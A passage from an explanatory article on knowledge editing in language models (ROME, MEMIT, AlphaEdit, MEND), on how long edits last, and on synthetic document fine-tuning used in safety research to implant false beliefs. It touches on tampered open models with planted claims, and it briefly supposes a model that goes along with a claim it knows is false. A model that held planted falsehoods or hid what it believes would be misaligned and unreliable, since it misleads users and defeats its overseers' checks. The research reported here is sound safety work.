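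Longer text can contain invented details that the scores don't measure. After the edit to Pierre Curie's profession, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, which fits the new profession but is made up. Meng and colleagues warned that an edited model will guess plausible new facts without any basis, so a corrected date for the bridge might come with an invented opening ceremony. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. The key comes from the subject's name, so an edit to "The Varne Bridge opened in" does not change how the model completes "A bridge that opened in 1936 is the". Changing the second completion takes another edit.

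### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the damage from successive edits builds up. In tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it worked well for ten successive edits but had begun to deteriorate by the 32nd. After 10,000 edits, all three performance measures were about 50 per cent, the result expected from choosing at random between the old and new answers.

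Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert a large batch of facts together. It calculates one change Δ to the matrix for the whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁

K₁ holds the keys of all the facts to be edited, one per column, and M₁ holds the values those keys should produce. R is the difference between the desired outputs and the current ones. C₀ represents existing knowledge, as C does in ROME. A typical setting gives that knowledge the weight of 15,000 stored facts.

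*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimises the squared errors on new and old facts together and can leave some error on both. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT maps the bridge's key to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target. The overlapping key moves to (0.4, 1), half the side effect ROME caused.

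MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix do less harm. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current result and the desired one. MEMIT then measures the gap again, and layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left. This continues until layer 8 closes the rest.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 per cent on efficacy, 88.6 per cent on paraphrases and 73.7 per cent on neighbours, the last down from 83.5 per cent before editing. On 10,000 real facts from zsRE, it raised the share of right answers from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent, and from 25.8 to 89.7 per cent on paraphrases. Making 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours. With only a few edits, ROME handled paraphrases better than MEMIT, probably because it enforces the new fact exactly.

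### AlphaEdit: keeping edits away from existing knowledge

A developer who corrects errors as users report them has to edit the model repeatedly instead of waiting for a batch of 10,000. Each round of MEMIT introduces some error into the model's existing knowledge, and these errors accumulate. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by allowing only changes that have no effect on the keys to be preserved.

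AlphaEdit collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. It then looks for the null space of these keys, meaning the directions in which none of them has any component. A standard decomposition of K₀K₀ᵀ finds these directions, and a projection matrix P removes everything else from an update. The projected update ΔP then satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same. With this restriction, the solution becomes

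ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds, which the method is also meant to preserve. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes.

Suppose (0.8, 0.6) is the only key to be preserved in the two-dimensional case. The one direction at right angles to it is (0.6, −0.8). Without the penalty, an update confined to that direction still sends the bridge's key to (0, 1) and leaves the output for (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. But the key (0, 1), which was not on the list, now produces about (1.33, −0.33). If the list had included both keys, no free direction would have remained and AlphaEdit could not have made the edit.

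Large layers have no perfectly unused directions, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when its measured use (its eigenvalue) falls below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only keys like those in the Wikipedia sample. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, made in rounds of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on efficacy and 94.2 on paraphrases, compared with 65.7 and 64.7 for MEMIT. Its neighbourhood success was 67.9 per cent, better than MEMIT's 51.6 but well below the unedited model's 89.5. That drop from the unedited model seems inconsistent with Fang and colleagues' claim that preserved knowledge remains unaffected.

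Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures on these three measures. They could not reproduce the published score for whether longer text fits the new fact (3.4 versus the original 32.4), and they found that the method's advantage varied across newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that one formula covers ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The formula is a weighted sum of the error on new facts and the error on old facts. MEMIT balances the two. As the weight on new facts grows without limit, the solution approaches ROME, and as the weight on old facts grows without limit, it approaches AlphaEdit. An engineer choosing among these methods is therefore largely deciding how much damage to accept elsewhere in exchange for a more exact correction.

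### Tracing does not predict the best layer

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact should be changed where the model recalls it. Meng and colleagues supported this by showing that, on average, edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to rewordings best in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest average effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the assumption fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at several layers.

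Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, stronger tracing results were correlated with slightly worse editing (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. An engineer would do better to use one layer that works well for every edit than to choose a layer for each fact from its tracing results.

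The team then tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening a correct one. They also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. In every test, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. The study covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. If that is right, an edit to the Varne Bridge's date may outweigh "1926" but leave it in place elsewhere in the model. The standard measures would not reveal this, because they are based only on the model's answers.

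### MEND: training a network to make the edits

MEND, which is older than ROME, doesn't try to locate facts. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, designed it to fix a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a single corrected answer tends to fail when the question is reworded and to change its answers to unrelated questions.

Fine-tuning works from a gradient, a table that gives the direction in which to move each weight to make the wanted answer more likely. MEND passes this gradient through a small additional network, the editor, which turns it into a better-aimed change. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, far too many for a small network to process. But the gradient for a single token is rank-one, like ROME's update, so it equals a column δ multiplied by a row uᵀ. The editor needs only these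 two lists, 20,000 numbers in all. It returns altered versions of them, δ̃ and ũ, and the edited matrix is

W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that the editor also learns. For a longer text, MEND adds up the changes for its tokens.

The editor learns from practice edits. In each round, it edits the model to give a new answer to one question, such as "Boris Johnson" for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" The training software then tests the edited model on a rewording ("Who is the UK PM?") and on an unrelated question, and adjusts the editor to reduce

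L = c × (−log P(new answer to the rewording)) + (change in the answers to the unrelated question)

The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. Training the editor takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with more than 10 billion weights, and each later edit is fast.

How well an edit generalises depends on the editor's training data. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact edits, its paraphrase success on GPT-2 XL rose from 65.4 to 97.0 per cent, but its neighbourhood success fell from 37.9 to 5.5 per cent. The random unrelated questions in its training had not taught it to leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. MEND's training also rewards correct answers to reworded questions but not to questions about an edit's consequences. *PropMEND* (2025) extends the method so that edits also update facts that depend on the edited one.

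The editor also learns to edit only one set of weights. As *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out, each edit moves the model further from the weights the editor trained on, until the editor no longer works. A later method, MALMEN, can make thousands of edits at once, but a developer who keeps changing the model may still have to retrain the editor.

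## Whether edited facts last

Researchers usually test an edit right after making it, with short questions that closely resemble the edited sentence. In a working product, a correction must still work for many other kinds of question, and after thousands of later corrections and further training. Edits do much worse under these conditions than on the standard tests, although results differ widely between methods and models.

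### Questions that build on the edited fact

Researchers call an edit's consequences for other answers its ripple effects. Some tests for them use multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two or more facts. A model asked who was president of the United States when the Varne Bridge opened has to recall the year and then match a president to it. It will answer Franklin Roosevelt if it uses 1936 and Calvin Coolidge if it still uses 1926.

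*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* cites the developers of an editing method called MEMIT-LTI, who found in 2025 that edited models often fail multi-hop questions. They blamed overfitting, in which the edit fits the model too closely to the sentence used to make it. The small model trained on an artificial world had also failed nearly all dependent questions.

A model can fail a multi-hop question because it reasons badly, even if the edit worked, so simpler tests give clearer evidence about the edit.

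### Scoring that gives away part of the answer

Many published success rates depend on teacher forcing, in which the testing software supplies the correct earlier words of an answer before the model predicts each new one. For example, John Russell Hind discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. If a model asked who discovered it gets the first word wrong, the software still gives it "John" before it predicts "Russell", and "John Russell" before it predicts "Hind". Users don't supply these words, so a wrong first word usually makes the whole answer wrong.

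*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that teacher forcing systematically inflates scores. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 questions from zsRE, the dataset of real questions and answers. They tested AlphaEdit and two newer methods. RLEdit learns to make edits by trial and reward, and UltraEdit, which needs no training, was built for very long series of edits. (Gu also led the work on UltraEdit, so the study is not an attack on a rival.)

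They then added a harder test, a multiple-choice question that offers both the model's old answer and the new one. The table shows the percentage of the time the model gave the new answer in each test.

| Method | Earlier words supplied | Model writes alone | Choice between old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
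| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Teacher forcing raised even the unedited model's score from 18.1 to 45.7 per cent by revealing part of the correct answer. All three editing methods scored at least 18 percentage points lower when the model had to write the whole answer itself. The drops were larger on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where UltraEdit fell from 74.2 to 23.3 per cent.

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for when an edited model writes the new answer but does not choose it when the old one is also an option. RLEdit and UltraEdit clearly showed this weakness, scoring only slightly above the unedited model on the multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit did not, and it scored slightly higher on that test than in free writing. This is good evidence that some edits displace the old answer, but it doesn't prove a deep change, because Slocum and colleagues found AlphaEdit's edits shallow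 under more demanding tests.

### How edits hold up against contrary text

Gu and colleagues also simulated a user who pastes in text supporting the old answer. They used short passages in which the unedited model had defended its original answers. With such text in the prompt, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 79.4 per cent. The unedited model chose it more often, 14 per cent of the time.

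Passages supporting the right answer raised the unedited model's score to 88.5 per cent, higher than any of the edits achieved without a passage.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether an engineer can change the same fact repeatedly. They first edited in 1,000 correct answers, then replaced them with false ones, then put the correct ones back. AlphaEdit's success at each stage, measured by the choice between answers, was 79.4, 56.6 and 56.8 per cent. RLEdit's fell from 41.9 to 8.4 per cent and recovered only to 27.8. None of the three methods returned the correction to its original strength, so the earlier edits had left traces that interfered with later ones. A developer who updated the name of the prime minister after every change of government might find each update weaker than the first.

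### Questions with "not" in them

An edited model should also avoid giving the new answer to prompts where it is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, after 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. One edit changed the model's answer for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else.

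In most of the tests, adding "not" to the prompt made surprisingly little difference to the model's answer. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 98.2 per cent of the ordinary prompts and 69.4 per cent of the negated ones. With AlphaEdit on zsRE, the figures were 94.2 and 87.5 per cent.

The team also reversed the test by editing in denials, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". When they then asked about the same facts without the negation, models edited with AlphaEdit gave the denied answer in 83 per cent of CounterFact cases. An engineer may know that a claim is wrong before anyone knows the correct answer, but editing in a denial such as "The Varne Bridge did not open in 1926" could make the model more likely to say 1926.

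This may be because the editing formulas attach the new answer to the last token of the subject's name, which comes before "is" or "is not". The edit can therefore link "Darrieux" to "English" almost regardless of the words in between.

The paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On a fourth dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, edited versions of Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts. The main results also lack figures for unedited models, which may also handle "not" badly, so the results do not show how much of the problem editing caused.

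In another of the paper's tests, the model had to say whether a statement combining the question and the new answer was true. After MEMIT edits to zsRE facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer 96.5 per cent of the time but called the matching statement true only 48.8 per cent of the time. For CounterFact's invented facts, the figures were 93.4 and 37.3 per cent. The edited model often stated the new fact in reply to one question and rejected it in reply to another.

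### Damage from a long series of edits

A long series of corrections can also harm the whole model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, then gave the edited models MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The unedited Qwen model scored 62.75 per cent, and guessing would score about 25 per cent.

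Three of the five pairings of model and method fell to about the level of guessing:

- AlphaEdit on Qwen scored 27.5 per cent.
- MEMIT on Mistral scored 24.25 per cent.
- LoRA, in an aggressive setting, scored 21.25 per cent on Mistral. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

Edit success stayed at 100 per cent in all these runs, and the usual check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual, so a developer who relied on those two measures would have released the model without knowing it was ruined.

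MEMIT ruined Mistral but left Qwen almost intact, with a score of 60.5 per cent. The order of the edits also affected Qwen's score. When Anand applied the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in three different orders, Qwen scored 27.5, 24.5 and 51.75 per cent. Batch size seems to have affected the score too, since a run that apparently used batches of 200 scored 57.5 per cent and one with batches of 50 scored 22.75 per cent.

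To save time, Anand estimated the model's existing knowledge from 20,000 text samples instead of the standard 100,000. AlphaEdit and MEMIT use that estimate to protect other facts, so the smaller sample may have made them look worse. Still, the replication by Suresh and Hariharan also gave uneven results across model families.

### Worse judgement about other facts

Anand also looked for damage that a knowledge test would miss. He took 174 facts that none of the edits had touched and that Qwen knew well. Before each question, the prompt included a passage that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or asserted a different one. Some of the conflicting passages presented the different answer as a genuine update, and others simply claimed it or cited an authority without support. For each question, he calculated

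M = log P(other answer) − log P(remembered answer)

M is positive when the model favours the other answer and negative when it favours its own. The further M is from zero, the more strongly the model favours that answer. Ideally, the model makes fewer mistakes when M is far from zero than when it is close, which would let a product decline to answer when M is close to zero.

Editing weakened this connection. Among the quarter of decisions the model made most firmly, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. This happened even with a cautious LoRA setting that left the MMLU score unchanged. Random weight changes of the same overall size had almost no effect. Random damage severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.25 per cent harmed judgement less than MEMIT did, so the harm seems to come from editing in particular.

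However, the cautious LoRA edits did harm that MMLU did not detect. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.8 to 29. On Mistral, the harm to judgement varied threefold with the order of the edits, so its size is uncertain.

In a final test, the models answered questions using a search system that always returned one correct document, one outdated document and one deliberately misleading document. The unedited Qwen model answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4 per cent after MEMIT edits and 47.1 per cent after the cautious LoRA edits. Anand calls this a stress test, since ordinary searches rarely return such an even mix of conflicting documents. But it shows that the edits also harmed answers about facts nobody meant to change. A model that has learned the right year for the Varne Bridge may have become worse at choosing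 between an archive and an inaccurate guidebook when it answers questions about other bridges.

### Making a long series behave like one batch

Collapse may be avoidable. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues began by observing that batch editing is far more stable than sequential editing. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. A batch method starts from the original weights, whereas a sequential method starts each time from weights that earlier edits have changed.

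Their remedy gives a sequential method the same result as a batch. It amounts to keeping two running totals:

A = λ₁ Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ

B = λ₁ Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ, where rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and the wanted value for edit number i, W₀ is the original weight matrix, and K₀ holds the keys of existing knowledge. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between new and old facts. Each new edit adds one term to each sum, and the edited weights are then

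W = W₀ + BA⁻¹

Because rᵢ measures the gap between the wanted value and the output of the *original* weights, every edit is calculated as if it had been part of one large batch from the start.

Liu and colleagues also worked out how much the weights can grow over t edits. Under their assumptions, growth can be proportional to t if a method ignores earlier edits, or to log t if it protects them, as AlphaEdit does. The new method keeps total growth within a fixed limit, however many edits there are. These are worst cases, and the weights may grow more slowly in practice.

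After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, made one at a time with the new form of MEMIT, 91.3 per cent of the edits succeeded, compared with 98.8 per cent after the first 1,000. The model largely avoided collapse, as its MMLU score fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. But the edits often failed on reworded prompts, where the success rate was 54.4 per cent after 1,000 edits and 49 per cent after 10,000. On zsRE that rate was much better, at 84.5 per cent after 10,000 edits. The model kept its original answer to only 8.8 per cent of the CounterFact prompts about other subjects, down from 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits. There is no figure for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of that low score is due to editing.

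The guaranteed match with batch editing is exact only when a method edits a single layer or treats each layer independently, and MEMIT normally does neither.

Simpler repairs have achieved less. Methods such as RECT and PRUNE trim each update after the editor calculates it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. In tests by Liu and colleagues, these methods delayed the collapse of a basic version of AlphaEdit by only a few hundred edits.

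A model may also take many edits without collapsing and still not accept them. Gu and colleagues credit UltraEdit with editing on the scale of a million facts, yet in their own test the model still preferred the old answer on most questions. AlphaEdit displaced old answers most successfully, but it also disturbed unrelated answers the most, and the model's scores on general tests fell as the edits accumulated. No method they compared made deep edits with little damage elsewhere.

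### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well edited facts and facts learned in pretraining survive further training on unrelated material. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and chose 100 others that the model had learned in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the edited models in four ways: on web text, on short factual statements, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on following instructions. They removed any training text that shared important words with the test facts, so that the training would not contradict or reinforce them.

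Editing reduced the share of pretrained facts that the model got right from 100 to about 80 per cent, and fine-tuning then barely changed that share. The edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well. ROME's edits were especially fragile, except when the model was fine-tuned on short factual statements like those used for editing. MALMEN, which uses a trained editing network, made edits that lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four cases, but not when the model was fine-tuned on the factual statements.

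One of the edits changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Before the edit, the model gave "Microsoft" a probability of only 25.8 per cent. Immediately afterwards, it gave "Apple" 99.2 per cent, but this fell to 29.7 per cent before the model had gone through half of the web text. After two full passes, the most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. A very confident answer straight after an edit is therefore no sign that the edit will last.

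"Microsoft" did not come back either. Wen and Zhang found that a model that lost an edit usually gave another wrong answer of the same kind, and seldom the original one. A model that lost its correction about the Varne Bridge might therefore say 1931, and a developer who checked only for the original 1926 would miss the failure.

### How much survives depends on the model

A much larger study shows how hard it is to predict which edits will survive. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Most used common-sense reasoning questions as the fine-tuning data. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to zsRE facts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

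| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J, but it removed most of those in Llama 2, which is similar in size. In the MEMIT tests, GPT-J could answer 26 per cent of zsRE questions before editing. If the other models could answer about as many before they were edited, few of their edits can have survived.

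The editing method also matters. In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning slightly raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits, from 77.9 to 81.2 per cent. In Llama 2, it reduced the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits from 86 to 22.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on questions rich in facts tended to do more damage than fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

Cheng and colleagues introduced a measure for the fate of individual edits:

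edit flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning)

The measure is useful because an overall success rate can hide changes in both directions. Fine-tuning sometimes makes a failed edit start working, perhaps by removing another edit that interfered with it. If ten edits stop working and ten others start, the success rate stays the same even though the model has lost ten corrections.

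However, the study's published flip ratios are hard to reconcile with its success rates. Its headline flip ratio is 25.27 per cent, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA fine-tuning. In the same test, the success rate fell from 89.8 to 50 per cent, which would mean that at least 44 per cent of the working edits had failed. The success rate gives partial credit for longer answers, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but for now it is the safer guide.

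Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internal numbers before and after each step. Fine-tuning changed them more than editing did, and across more layers. Edits that survived had produced larger changes than edits that disappeared. In the examples the team examined by hand, surviving edits often had common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano". Edits with rare words as answers, such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi), were more likely to be lost.

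Freezing the edited layers during later training may protect the edits. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Wen and Zhang edited an early layer and then fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40. The edited facts survived as well as the pretrained ones did. Cheng and colleagues reported that a similar precaution failed to protect edits in Llama 2, but the figures behind that finding conflict with their main results. A model with frozen layers also learns new tasks more slowly, and if a long series of edits came to occupy every layer, no layers would be left to train.

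A simpler approach is to keep a list of corrections and apply them after fine-tuning. The developer then has to repeat the edits after every round of training. The running totals in Liu and colleagues' method would not carry over, because they depend on the keys and outputs of one set of weights.

### Harmful edits fade too

The same fragility can help a developer who starts from a model that somebody else has tampered with. A company that downloads an open model may not know who has edited it, but ordinary fine-tuning for its own purposes might remove much of the planted material, even if nobody has found it.

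Fine-tuning is an unreliable defence against planted claims, because the same fine-tuning that removed most edits from Llama 2 left 99 per cent of them working in GPT-J. A company that does not know what an attacker inserted also does not know which questions to test the model on afterwards. Even when a planted claim fades, the model may replace it with another wrong answer, as happened when "Intel" replaced "Apple".

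## Correcting a model by training it on true text

Editing methods calculate a change to a few layers. A developer can instead correct a model by training it on text, which is how it learned the mistake. Fine-tuning on a single corrected sentence generalises poorly, so synthetic document fine-tuning uses thousands of generated documents that treat one claim as fact in many different settings.

The main experiments with this method implant falsehoods, because AI safety researchers want test models whose false beliefs they already know. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes its frequent use of the method in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. The results of these experiments are still relevant to correction, because the training procedure is the same for true and false claims.

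### From one claim to 40,000 documents

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They started from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then generated ideas for particular documents of each kind, wrote them out in full and revised them.
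3. The team put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. As in pretraining, the model practised predicting the next word.

For the Varne Bridge, the documents might include a local history, an engineering lecture and a council notice about the centenary in 2036.

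The third step is meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim where it isn't relevant. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The model isn't trained to predict the tag itself, so it learns to write about the subject after seeing the tag and mentions the subject less elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues found that the tag and the web pages greatly reduced stray mentions with little effect on the belief. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text or using fewer documents reduced the model's bias towards the subject but also affected how far it accepted the false claim.

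The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so a full set came to 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. The false belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

The variety of the documents mattered most for how widely the model used the claim. When the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct instructions, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Documents that stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another also helped. Making the documents more realistic or replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made little difference.

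Adding a warning at the top of each document, explaining that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened the model's belief in only the most absurd claims. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it, but training on the text still changed its answers. Training a model on articles that debunk a myth may therefore teach it the myth if the articles repeat it at length, even when they label it false. The team found one way to block the effect. They trained the model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the claim was true, and the belief disappeared when they removed the instruction.

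### How deep the implanted beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which a model uses, defends and internally represents an implanted claim as it does knowledge from pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
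| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared the method with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective set. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and edited them into the model one at a time.

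To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, but AlphaEdit did badly, often conveying one detail of the claim without the rest. The documents were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers excluded any it found ambiguous, so the scores cover only answers that clearly supported or contradicted the claim.

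The team told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. It also asked them to find the errors in a text based on the implanted claim. Under this pressure, prompted models often dropped the claim, while those trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. Longer reasoning also had little effect. When Qwen3-32B was told to look for contradictions and given up to about 1,200 tokens of written reasoning, it changed its position part-way through in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Corrections made with documents may therefore be less likely to disappear when a model reasons before answering, though newer models may be better at questioning what they have learned.

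The team tested the models internally with linear probes, simple statistical classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a model. A standard probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though they gave up the claim when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep change.

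The team also trained a stricter probe to find any pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 statements and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each statement. The probe identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a claim as false does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

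Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief in another way, by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B while it produced an answer. After the model was trained on documents about one false claim, these words surfaced no more strongly for that claim than for true ones, but they still surfaced for other false claims.

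### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text about the law, it correctly identified the law as false. This is probably because training on documents about one claim leaves most of a model's related knowledge unchanged. A model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites from a vast amount of text that fits the real law of gravity, and it can use that knowledge to reach the right answer when a question is related to it.

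Before training, the team gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability was a fairly good predictor of most of their later measures of how well a claim took hold, with an r² of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect prediction. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility in words was less useful. Egregiously false claims also needed more documents. For one such claim, 80 per cent of answers followed the falsehood after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50 per cent did after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents. Sutradhar and Roger also found such claims hard to implant with their own version of the method.

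This is mildly encouraging for corrections. The date 1936 contradicts a guidebook and its copies, but it doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about bridges in general, and the ferry timetable and the mayor's diary would support it. A popular misconception should be harder to correct, because the training data will contain other text based on it.

### What implanting a falsehood leaves unproved

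Like most tests of editing, these experiments mostly replace a right answer with a wrong one. They show that training on documents can displace an established answer and spread the new one to related questions, but not how well it removes an error from pretraining, when the model may have learned the true answer only weakly. The tests of self-scrutiny and debate leave the weights unchanged, so they do not show whether the new belief would survive further fine-tuning.

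The tests themselves are also open to objection, because a capable model might go along with a claim it can still recognise as false, and questioning could not expose this for certain. A stricter test would be to implant 100 false facts, train the model to tell 50 of them from true facts, and then check whether it can sort the other 50. If it can, something in the weights still marks the implanted facts as different. The strict probe is a milder version of this test, and most implanted facts failed it. The same approach would work for corrections. If a model could be trained to pick out its corrected facts, it would still carry a record of which ones someone had changed, and perhaps of what the corrections replaced.

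Training on one claim can also affect unrelated answers. Sutradhar and Roger gave their models sentences such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compared the probability of "real" for genuine things and for invented ones like orrenite. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling the two apart, even though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Correcting a model with true text would avoid this problem if the false content caused it, but not if the cause was training narrowly on one claim.

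The method needs a new training run for every set of facts, which is slow for a developer who finds new errors every week. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim placed in the prompt before each document. The model learned to treat any claim placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims absent from its training, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. But when challenged, these models abandoned the claim more often than models trained on a single claim, and someone has to supply the right claim each time.

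### A guessing game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on repeated false sentences, then tried to correct the models by training them on true ones. Their main test, Guess the Capital, measures whether a model's answers about a fact lead to the right decision.

The researchers trained two copies of each model on text that differed only in certain statements. For example, one copy learned that the capital of France is Berlin, and the other that it is Paris. They tested both copies with a game that neither had seen in training. Each round uses eight city cards, including the true and false capitals, but the model never sees all eight together. It answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers.

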